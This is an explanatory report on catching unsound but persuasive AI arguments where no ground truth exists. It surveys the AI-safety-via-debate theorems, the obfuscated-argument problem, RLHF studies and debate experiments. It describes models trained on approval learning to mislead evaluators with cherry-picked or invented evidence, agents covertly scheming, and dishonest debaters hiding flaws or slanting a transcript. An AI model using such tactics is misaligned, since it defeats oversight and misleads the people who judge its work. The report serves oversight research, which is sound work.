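# Detecting persuasive but unsound AI arguments where no ground truth exists

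## What makes an unsound argument hard to catch

Language models now write long arguments on questions in ethics, decision theory and AI safety theory that no experiment or proof can settle. Some of these arguments are wrong but can read as well as correct ones. Researchers have proposed ways to catch them without knowing the right answer, including debate between AI systems, cross-examination by independent models, checks of consistency and consequences, and requests for concrete counterexamples.

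Suppose an AI system submits a theory of how a reasoning system could justifiably trust a successor it has built, a problem with its own technical history. The builder cannot check each of the successor's future conclusions, because it built the successor to reach conclusions that it could not reach itself. It has to accept them all based on what it knows about the design. The theory states a condition on designs and argues that any system meeting the condition may rightly trust a successor that also meets it. The text is clear and deals with the obvious objections, and several specialists find no error in it. Engineers could build such a system and watch it for years, but good behaviour would not show whether the system was trustworthy or just lucky.

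*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical counterpart to this case, a plan in which each generation of AI agents works with human researchers to assemble evidence that the next generation is not "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 supplies the evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 the evidence about Agent 2, and humans delegate more of the work at each step. Most of that evidence would come from experiments, but someone still has to judge what the experiments imply. The paper classes this judgement as a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", one that lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Automated safety research has so far produced its measurable results on problems that are easier to evaluate. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*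 (2026) covers ten known failures that benchmarks or automated audits can score, and warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

### Valid, sound, persuasive

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), a collection of critiques scored by experts, gives an example: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and it is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises. The second premise looks like a description of Aunt Dahlia's opinions, but it implies, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, so a reader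 who checks only whether the conclusion follows will miss the problem.

Few prose arguments are deductive from end to end, so "unsound" must also cover arguments whose reasons support the conclusion less strongly than the author claims. Persuasiveness is a text's tendency to bring a given audience to accept its conclusion. Unlike soundness, it varies with the audience's background and patience.

Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the correct answer (the "ground truth" in machine learning) and no widely accepted method exists for resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a standard example.

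Mathematics lacks the first feature. Nobody may know whether a conjecture is true, but mathematicians agree on what would settle it, and once someone has written a proof in a formal language a computer program can check every line. Language models do write compelling false proofs, as Bowkis and colleagues note, but a proof checker is indifferent to how compelling they are. Forecasts lack the first feature too, because time will tell. (A forecast about the distant future is a borderline case, since its answer arrives too late for whoever has to act on it now.)

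Many subjects mix the two sorts of question. In voting theory, proof can settle whether a set of axioms is inconsistent, but whether an axiom captures what people mean by fairness is a conceptual question. The successor theory may likewise contain a theorem that a machine can verify, but verification would leave open whether the theorem's formal condition is what anyone means by justified trust. A verified proof could easily make the whole text look safer than it is.

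Cooper and colleagues hold that even when conceptual questions have no accessible answers, arguments about them are easier to judge than conclusions, at least when the judge knows what has already been said. For example, the objection that utilitarianism struggles with infinite quantities of utility is sensible against a proponent who has not addressed it, but nearly irrelevant against one who has restricted the theory to finite cases. Two readers can agree on that while disagreeing about utilitarianism itself. Cooper and colleagues concede that their thesis is hard to justify theoretically. They point instead to the history of philosophy, in which few of the large debates have ended but both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important. Every method of catching unsound conceptual arguments relies on some version of this thesis.

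### Two errors, and what a reader's conviction is worth

The evaluator, the person or body that must decide whether to rely on the successor theory, can accept it when it is unsound (a false acceptance) or reject it when it is sound (a false rejection). A false rejection throws away a result that might have been useful and perhaps urgent. An evaluator who rejects everything never makes a false acceptance, so a low rate of one error means little unless we also know the rate of the other.

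Scientists have made both errors, and experiments have often corrected them. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues, who use this example, argue that AI safety research has no safe equivalent to this kind of correction, because an over-optimistic assessment can lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. There may be no experiment that could correct an error in the successor theory.

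Without ground truth, readers are left with their sense that an argument is good. That sense is evidence only to the extent that sound arguments convince them more often than unsound ones, and the usual way of training language models can shrink this difference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This rewards whatever raters approve of, including unsound arguments that convince them.

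*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback affected human evaluation on tasks with known correct answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice; in the other, it wrote a program. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised their approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely changed how often the model was right. When the training signal imitated human judgements of the same question-answering task, evaluators accepted 41.0 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65.1 per cent after it. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, worse than random guessing. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting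 evidence and to argue consistently for false claims, sometimes with subtle causal fallacies.

These models were small by present standards, and the evaluators had only three minutes. Specialists with a month to read the successor theory would surely do better. But they would lack the correct answers that made the experiment possible by letting Wen and colleagues count the mistakes.

Unsound arguments can be hard to catch even when the AI has no intention to deceive. In Wen and colleagues' study, a detection method that had found deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did no better than chance on the misleading outputs. Bowkis and colleagues describe a kind of selection in which training on approval reduces the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they miss. We should therefore expect a model trained this way to produce arguments with few visible faults,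 whether or not the arguments are sound.

### The layperson and the two experts

The difficulty of judging someone who knows more than oneself is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form, the "novice/two-expert problem". Two putative experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field that he is willing to rely on, and no time or ability to become an expert before he must decide. Goldman lists five sources of evidence open to him:

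- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rival's;
- agreement from further experts;
- appraisals of the two by "meta-experts", including formal credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman thinks the track record may be the best of these, and his explanation of how a novice could check one shows why conceptual questions are so awkward. A layperson may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it at another. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. An astronomer who keeps making correct predictions of this kind must have some knowledge that the novice lacks. With the successor theory, there will never be a time when a novice can check the answer in this way.

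Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if laypeople can't test expertise in it and it has no link to another field where they can. Particle physics is too hard for most people to test directly, but nuclear engineers depend on it and everyone can see whether a reactor works. Morality and aesthetics seem to have neither a test nor a link, and Nguyen suspects that philosophy may be in the same position. Outsiders have little reason to trust credentials in a field like this. A passenger can trust a licence in aeronautical engineering because planes rarely crash, but there is no comparable evidence to support a licence in moral theory.

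An AI's excellent record in mathematics or programming does not show that its skill extends to conceptual argument. This is an instance of what Bowkis and colleagues call the problem of generalisation, and they point out that nobody can measure generalisation to a task where nobody can score performance.

Agreement among experts fares better, under a condition that Goldman derives from probability theory. Let X and Y be two experts who both accept a hypothesis H. Y's agreement adds to the evidence that X's acceptance has already given only if

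P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) > P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false).

A second endorsement of a theory adds evidence only if the second endorser is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right. A guru's blind follower fails this test because he accepts whatever the guru accepts, true or false. So does anyone who follows the guru only some of the time but is no more likely to do so when the guru is right. Suppose a second model endorses 90 per cent of the sound theories that a first model has endorsed. If it also endorses 90 per cent of the unsound ones, its endorsement adds no evidence. If it endorses only 60 per cent of the unsound ones, its endorsement raises the odds in favour of the theory by half. Models that share training data are unlikely to have the independence this requires, and copies of one model are even less likely to. Bowkis and colleagues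 imagine ten papers by the same AI agent that all seem to support one conclusion and all rest on one unnoticed assumption.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) grants that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he rejects the general principle that Goldman draws on and holds that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. If he is right, agreement between related models may deserve more weight than Goldman would give it. To judge how much more, an evaluator would still have to know a good deal about how the models came to agree.

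An evaluator can find evidence of bias even without a track record. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because a novice will find it hard to detect and it undermines the testimony of everyone the novice might consult. Training models on approval seems to create this kind of bias. It gives the evaluator a reason to discount every model trained that way, but little help in choosing between two of them.

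A novice can seldom judge the premises of an expert's argument directly, but Goldman thinks the novice can still compare experts indirectly. If one expert has a rebuttal to everything her rival offers and the rival never rebuts her, she probably knows more. He treats this as a fallible sign, and quick, smooth answers as a worse one, because skilled debaters can give such answers without having the knowledge. Language models can generate rebuttals very easily, so their rebuttals are even weaker evidence of knowledge.

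An evaluator who knows something about the subject can assess an adviser better than a complete novice can. Nguyen describes an academic adviser who keeps raising arguments that the student had not thought of and, on reflection, finds better than his own. This gives the student good reason to rank the adviser above himself, even where no independent test of expertise exists. But he depends on his own reflection to recognise the better argument, and Nguyen warns more broadly that people with flawed judgement choose flawed experts, who then confirm the flaws. The danger is greater when the adviser has been trained to win the student's approval.

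### Four checks

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) distinguishes two broad ways of choosing between conflicting experts: assessing the issue oneself and assessing the experts' reliability. Goldman and his successors chose to assess the experts, because experts know the issue better than any novice can. That approach is much less appealing without track records. The four checks mostly assess the issue itself, and are meant to divide it into pieces that a less expert evaluator can judge.

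In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, or one defends an answer and the other attacks it. A critic of the successor theory would try to narrow the dispute to one premise that the judge can assess. Proponents of debate hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

In cross-examination, the evaluator questions the model that wrote the theory, along with separate copies of it or other models, without letting any of them see the others' answers. If "trust" means different things in different replies, the evaluator has found something to question further.

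A consistency check tests whether a system's answers to related questions can all be true, or all be rational, together. A consequence check applies a theory to other cases. If the theory implies that a system should trust a successor with an obvious defect, the evaluator has to decide whether to accept that implication or give up the theory.

An evaluator can ask for a counterexample, a specific case in which a general claim fails. Here, that would be a design that meets the theory's condition but does not deserve trust. A single genuine case refutes the claim, however convincing the theory sounds, and an evaluator who could never have found the case may still be able to check it.

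Each check gives the evaluator a signal but leaves something to decide unaided. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false, but the evaluator must still work out which. A proposed counterexample may depend on a reading that the claim's author never intended. The hardest result to interpret is finding no error, because the argument may be sound or the check may have been too weak to find the fault. The specialists found no error in the successor theory, and how much that result counts as evidence depends on how often they find errors in theories that do contain them.

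## What has been proved about debate

Theorists have studied debate more closely than any of the other checks. Their theorems quantify how likely a fault is to go uncaught when two capable AI systems argue about it. That likelihood depends heavily on how the argument is structured. The theorems also all assume that the judge rules correctly on small claims, which is a strong assumption for conceptual questions.

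### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way of training AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. In its simplest form it goes as follows:

1. Two agents, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
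5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and developers train each agent to maximise its chance of winning.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold in some settings and fail in others.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither lists every relevant consideration, such as beaches and temperatures, and if Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses. A debate therefore follows one path through the tree of all possible arguments. If both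 agents play as well as possible, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger from the final score without understanding the moves.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this narrowing with the task of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and she answers 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 up. Bob points to the upper half, which contains only 10. Alice splits that half, Bob again points to the false part, and after about seven rounds she is left claiming that a single number, perhaps 99, is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and notice that 99 is 9 times 11. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, the debate takes about n rounds.

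To find out how far this can go, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P. If an agent may propose a solution x for H to check, H can handle the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, it can handle questions of the form "is there an x such that H accepts whatever y the opponent chooses?" Each further statement adds a quantifier:

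∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

When the number of statements in a debate can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems debate can solve are those in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. For each of these problems, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play leads to the right answer.

Optimal play is a demanding assumption. Bob could point to the false half only because he knew the true count, and the theorem places no limit on the agents' computing power. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

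Under the same assumption, the judge needs to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly, whatever the dishonest agent does. In the paper's main construction, Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a circuit of s gates. Bob either accepts the result or gives the address of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs, for a total of log₂ s + 3 bits. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

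Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries a judge needs at around 20 for an input of a million bits, which is close to the theoretical minimum. Under the same formula, a computation that needs a circuit of a trillion gates would require about 43. The judge uses most of these queries to read an address given by Bob, one of the debaters, and makes only one substantive check. That check compares a gate with its truth table, which a premise about justified trust doesn't have. The paper leaves open how many queries the judge would need if the debaters had limited computing power, or if the answers came from human values.

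### A fault that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of the game with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules, for example by letting a debater cross-examine a saved copy of an opponent who kept shifting the meaning of a term. But they found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, where a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater knew existed but couldn't find.

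One of Barnes and Christiano's examples uses RSA-2048, a very large number that computers can easily show to be composite but that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors. He picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't say which without locating a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would make debate fail, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist.

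Their example from formal logic is harder to dismiss. A debater wants to defend a false statement F. He picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either debater knows, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The dishonest debater then defends each claim with two more, using a new fifty-fifty statement each time. For example, to support A, he picks B and claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there would be 1,024 claims, still with only one false. The honest debater can be certain that F is false and still have no better way to attack the argument than picking a claim at random.

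A judge can't simply reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of their physics problems, the argument trees had around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident at the end of a branch to favour the honest side. A dishonest debater can respond to such an honest argument as an honest debater responds to an obfuscated one, by insisting that it contains an error but admitting that he can't say where. In both cases, the few steps a judge might sample will probably be correct.

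Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only what the debaters could verify with that power. This reduces what debate can settle from the originally promised PSPACE to a much smaller complexity class called MA, in which one party writes a proof of moderate length and a verifier checks it using some randomness.

### Two repairs and their conditions

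*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has one debater, Alice, write out her complete argument instead of narrowing the dispute over successive rounds. Each step must be one that a person could check, given enough time. The other debater, Bob, reads the whole argument and objects if he finds a faulty step, and the judge examines only that step. The protocol is doubly efficient because an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument becomes. In the paper's example of an AI-written contract, a human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences. Obfuscation fails because the faulty step must appear in the written argument, where Bob can find it.

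They also cover human judges whose answers vary. Alice then has to state how likely each step is to come out one way or the other, and if Bob disputes an estimate, repeated judgements of that step settle it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a version in which the number of repetitions is 192·d²·log₂ 100, where d is 150K rounded up and K measures how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the final answer. This number is constant for a given K, but it can be very large. For K = 1 it is about 29 million judgements of one step (own arithmetic), because the judge must detect errors of about 1 part in 600. The constants come from a proof and were not chosen for practical use.

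The main difficulty is that the models must be able to produce the whole argument in a form humans can check, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues name as a key limitation. Such an argument could be enormously long for a subject that depends on specialist concepts.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) brings back the narrowing and changes who has to find the fault. In the revised version by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable he thinks they are, individually and together, rather than attacking them. Alice must then choose a sub-claim where she thinks his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and in the final round human judgement shows who was right.

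The new rules work well against the logical trick with four claims. Bob knows that exactly one claim is false but not which, so he gives each a 75 per cent chance of being true and gives F no chance. Alice would have to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If she doesn't know which claim is false either, the one she picks will be true 75 per cent of the time, as Bob estimated, so on average she earns nothing. When neither debater can find the flaw, Alice now loses, whereas Bob lost under the old rules.

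An honest Alice must still be able to win, which requires a stable argument. A division into sub-claims is ρ-stable if changing each sub-claim's probability by at most ε changes the main claim's probability by at most ρε. So if Bob's estimate for the main claim is off by some amount, his estimate for at least one sub-claim must be off by at least that amount divided by ρ, and Alice can pursue that sub-claim in the next round. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round to make up for the shrinking errors. Alice must also know the right answers to the sub-claims.

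The revised paper says only that the protocol "mitigates" the problem, and it gives several reasons for caution. The protocol rejects a correct argument if Alice can find no stable way of dividing it, since it cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. Bob's workload grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims at each level, so that number has to stay small. The main theorem in an earlier preprint also contained an error. It came from defining stability with conditional probabilities, and three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected it. (This was a mathematical argument by specialists, and the fault lay in a definition.)

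*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) adds two objections, although its four authors also co-wrote the revised paper. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over a range of questions, so she may still get away with a false answer to some of them. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's in a potentially complicated way, which makes it harder to learn through training than a strategy that works against any opponent.

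Barnes and Christiano raised the most serious practical objection before the protocol existed. They accepted that debate might work for arguments robust enough to fail only if they contain many flaws, which include stable arguments. But they believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that are either that robust or small enough to search for a single flaw. The 2025 result does not show that they were wrong.

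### How much depends on one claim

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol that covers the same stable arguments with a stronger guarantee. In their example, a claim counts as justified if a majority of the papers in some field are correct and support it. Suppose Alice lists two thirds of the papers as meeting both conditions. If the claim is unjustified, she must have wrongly listed at least a sixth of all the papers. Those make up at least a quarter of her list, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie if he picks one paper from the list at random.

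Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. A single false entry would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses immediately if he is right.

The measure behind this objection is fractional block sensitivity. Take the agreed rule that turns answers about the sub-claims into an answer about the main claim, together with the answers Alice has given. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing her answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more, such that for every sub-claim the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the largest total weight that this permits:

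ρ = max Σ w(B), where Σ w(B) over the blocks containing i is at most 1 for each sub-claim i.

With 50 papers out of 99, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. With two thirds of the papers, every sensitive block must contain at least a quarter of the listed papers, so far fewer blocks fit within the limit and ρ is 4.

Bob's strategy comes from a second way of calculating ρ. He assigns each sub-claim i a weight t(i) so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1 and the total weight is as small as possible. This smallest total equals ρ. He then picks sub-claim i with probability t(i)/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers must form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false answer, even if he doesn't know which answers are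 false.

The debate then repeats on the chosen sub-claim. After d levels, a human judges the remaining claim. If the original answer was false, this claim is also false with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. To catch Alice reliably, the debaters must repeat the whole debate a number of times proportional to ρᵈ. This holds for each individual question, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

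Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better. If every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ times to be right with probability 1 − ε, even with an honest Bob and a view of the whole tree. This count includes the times Bob consults his own knowledge of what a human would say, so the bound also covers doubly-efficient debate, which can use very few real human judgements because Bob reads everything. The proof assumes that nobody can see how the human judge arrives at answers. A protocol would have to relax that assumption to avoid the bound, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so by reading human judgement like a program's code.

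### Long chains

Conceptual arguments are often long chains. The successor theory might start from a definition of trust and proceed through 20 necessary steps to its condition on designs. Reversing any one step reverses the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 20. If each step depends on 20 further claims in the same way, and each of those on 20 more, the amount of checking needed over three levels is 20³, or 8,000. That is also the number of claims at the bottom level, so random checking has no real advantage over examining every one.

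The table compares this chain with other forms of argument. The sensitivities follow from Li and colleagues' definition, and the remaining figures are this report's own calculations.

| Form of the argument | Sensitivity | Cost over three levels | Claims at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 needed, two thirds claimed | about 4 | about 64 | 970,299 |
| Majority of 99 needed, 50 claimed | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
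| 20 steps, all necessary | 20 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 20 considerations, any 4 of which may fail | 4 | 64 | 8,000 |

Alice can't do better by grouping the steps differently. If she repeatedly halves a 20-step chain, each level has a sensitivity of only 2, but reaching single steps takes five levels, and the sensitivities multiply to 2⁵, or 32.

Under a limit of, say, 10, Alice would lose with this chain even if every step were correct, which would be a false rejection. Li and colleagues think the restriction is natural, because one should be very suspicious of an argument that is highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence and relies on fuzzy human judgement for each of them. A simple calculation supports this view. If 20 necessary steps are independent and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36 per cent. An evaluator who rejected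 the successor theory on these grounds would therefore often be rejecting a theory that deserved little confidence anyway. The restriction does more harm when the steps are nearly certain, but many arguments of that kind are formal enough for a proof checker.

An argument from many partly independent considerations does much better, as the last row shows. But the protocol requires a rule for how the sub-claims determine the main claim. Everyone must accept this rule at the outset, and a person must be able to see easily that it is right for the case. Li and colleagues could stipulate a majority vote for the published papers. Nobody has a comparable rule for how many objections utilitarianism can survive, and people who disagree about utilitarianism often disagree about this too. Irving and colleagues anticipated the difficulty. They thought debate could handle several lines of evidence that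 combine through a simple operation such as addition, but were unsure about other cases.

Some expert knowledge may not fit into any such structure. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write down an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify step by step. Their confidence may come from long experience with similar problems. A philosopher who sees at once that an objection misses the point may be unable to write down such an argument, and she might lose a debate to someone with a tidier one.

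On many conceptual questions, the best answer may be that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified, but they recognize that debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always won. We would notice if debaters did this constantly, but we might not notice if they claimed to know the answer to a question they should have left open.

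### The judge as the standard of correctness

In all of these theorems, the judge's answers to the final small claims are correct by definition. The later papers model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers each question the debaters or judge ask. Irving and colleagues' procedure H has much the same role. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss AI-written contracts in the doubly-efficient paper, they say explicitly that human judgement defines what is correct. Roughly, they prove that a debate can reach the conclusion people would reach if they examined every step carefully. If people would approve a false step even after careful examination, Bob cannot win by challenging it.

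The argument about Aunt Dahlia could fail in this way. A debate might narrow it down to the premise that all her beliefs are true. A judge who mistook this for a harmless description of her opinions would accept it, and the protocol would return the conclusion that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Repeating the debate would not help. Repetition averages out random variation in a judge's answers, but even 29 million repetitions would not remove a systematic error. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study made a systematic error of this sort when they accepted most of a trained model's wrong answers, though they were judging whole answers in a few minutes and a debate would give them something smaller to judge.

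Making the claims smaller does help when the judge can check them mechanically. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof in category theory. Both debaters accept that free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that she is wrong. This works only because the terms have fixed meanings, and Irving and colleagues point out that people constantly reason with complex concepts that nobody can formalise. "Justified trust" is one such concept. A judge deciding whether a design deserves trust needs to understand it, and a small claim about it may be no easier to judge than the large one.

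An oracle also gives the same answer, or answers with the same probabilities, whatever the debaters said before the question, whereas human judges can be influenced by what they have just read. Holland and colleagues study a related gap that remains even if the verdict is correct. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice's probability estimates only have to be accurate within a certain tolerance, so she can shade them slightly in one direction and still win as often. The transcript then carries information about a question the judge never meant to ask, and the amount can grow in proportion to the length of the debate. Their proof concerns the information in the transcript, not its effect on a reader's beliefs. Even so, an evaluator who reads a debate about the successor theory might reach the right verdict but come away with a slanted view of something else, because of how Alice chose among equally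 accurate statements.

Irving and colleagues were concerned about the judge from the start. They cite research on belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and ask whether anything Bob says could change the mind of a judge who already believes Alice's false opening statement. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, training judges, and finding out which kinds of question people judge badly. A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes, and the other remedies require some way of telling good judgements from bad ones.

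Some researchers believe that above a certain threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can achieve, and that nobody yet knows whether people are above it. Researchers can look for the threshold by running debates on questions whose answers they already know. To apply the results to conceptual questions, they would have to assume that people judge small claims about ethics or justified trust about as well as they judge small claims about physics.

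## Debate experiments where the judge does not know the answer

Researchers test debate on questions that they can answer but the judge cannot. They hope this puts the judge in much the same position as an evaluator facing a question that nobody can answer.

Experimenters use several methods to ensure that the judge doesn't know the answer. Some give the debaters a text and hide it from the judge. Others choose subjects that few laypeople know about, or have a weaker language model judge a stronger one. In the most common format, two copies of one model defend assigned answers, one right and one wrong, and the judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

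A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time after a debate may have known most of the answers already. Experimenters therefore also ask for the judge's answer before the debate, or have other judges answer without help. They also run consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge can often question it. Researchers use consultancy to imitate training on human approval, where a rater sees only one model's case for its own output. The consultant defends the wrong answer in about half of the sessions, so a judge who always believed it would be right about half the time.

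If judges do better after debate than after consultancy, debate may have helped them or consultancy may have misled them. Consultancy is also an artificially weak baseline when the consultant has to defend an answer it would never have chosen. "Open consultancy" makes the comparison fairer by letting the consultant pick its own answer.

### Passages that the judge could not read

The early experiments used reading comprehension. *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) found no benefit from very short debates, and a follow-up with two turns had the same result. In *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (Michael et al., 2023), the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found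 gains in the same set-up for both human judges and weaker AI judges, and the gains grew when the debaters were optimised for persuasiveness.

A debater who has read a passage the judge can't see can help simply by quoting it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included mathematics, coding and logic tasks with no hidden text. On these tasks, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered directly, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

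### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Evaluators usually have opinions on conceptual questions before they read an argument. Two recent studies measured how debate affects people who already have opinions on factual questions.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements from people on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. For each subject they wrote a true and a false general claim, and ten pairs of specific statements. The false general claim about aircraft is that nobody has built one that reliably flies faster than sound. Someone who believes this will probably also believe the false statement in one of the pairs, that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight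 in the 1970s. The true statement is that it banned such flights.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Carro and colleagues required the dishonest debater to argue from the false general claim. In a debate about aircraft, the honest debater cited Concorde, and its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Each human judge read only one debate.

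Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics, who took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could question them.

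The table gives the percentage of judges who chose the right answer before and after each procedure.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, all | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| – true general belief | 61.7 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| – false general belief | 20.0 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
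| – mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| – sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

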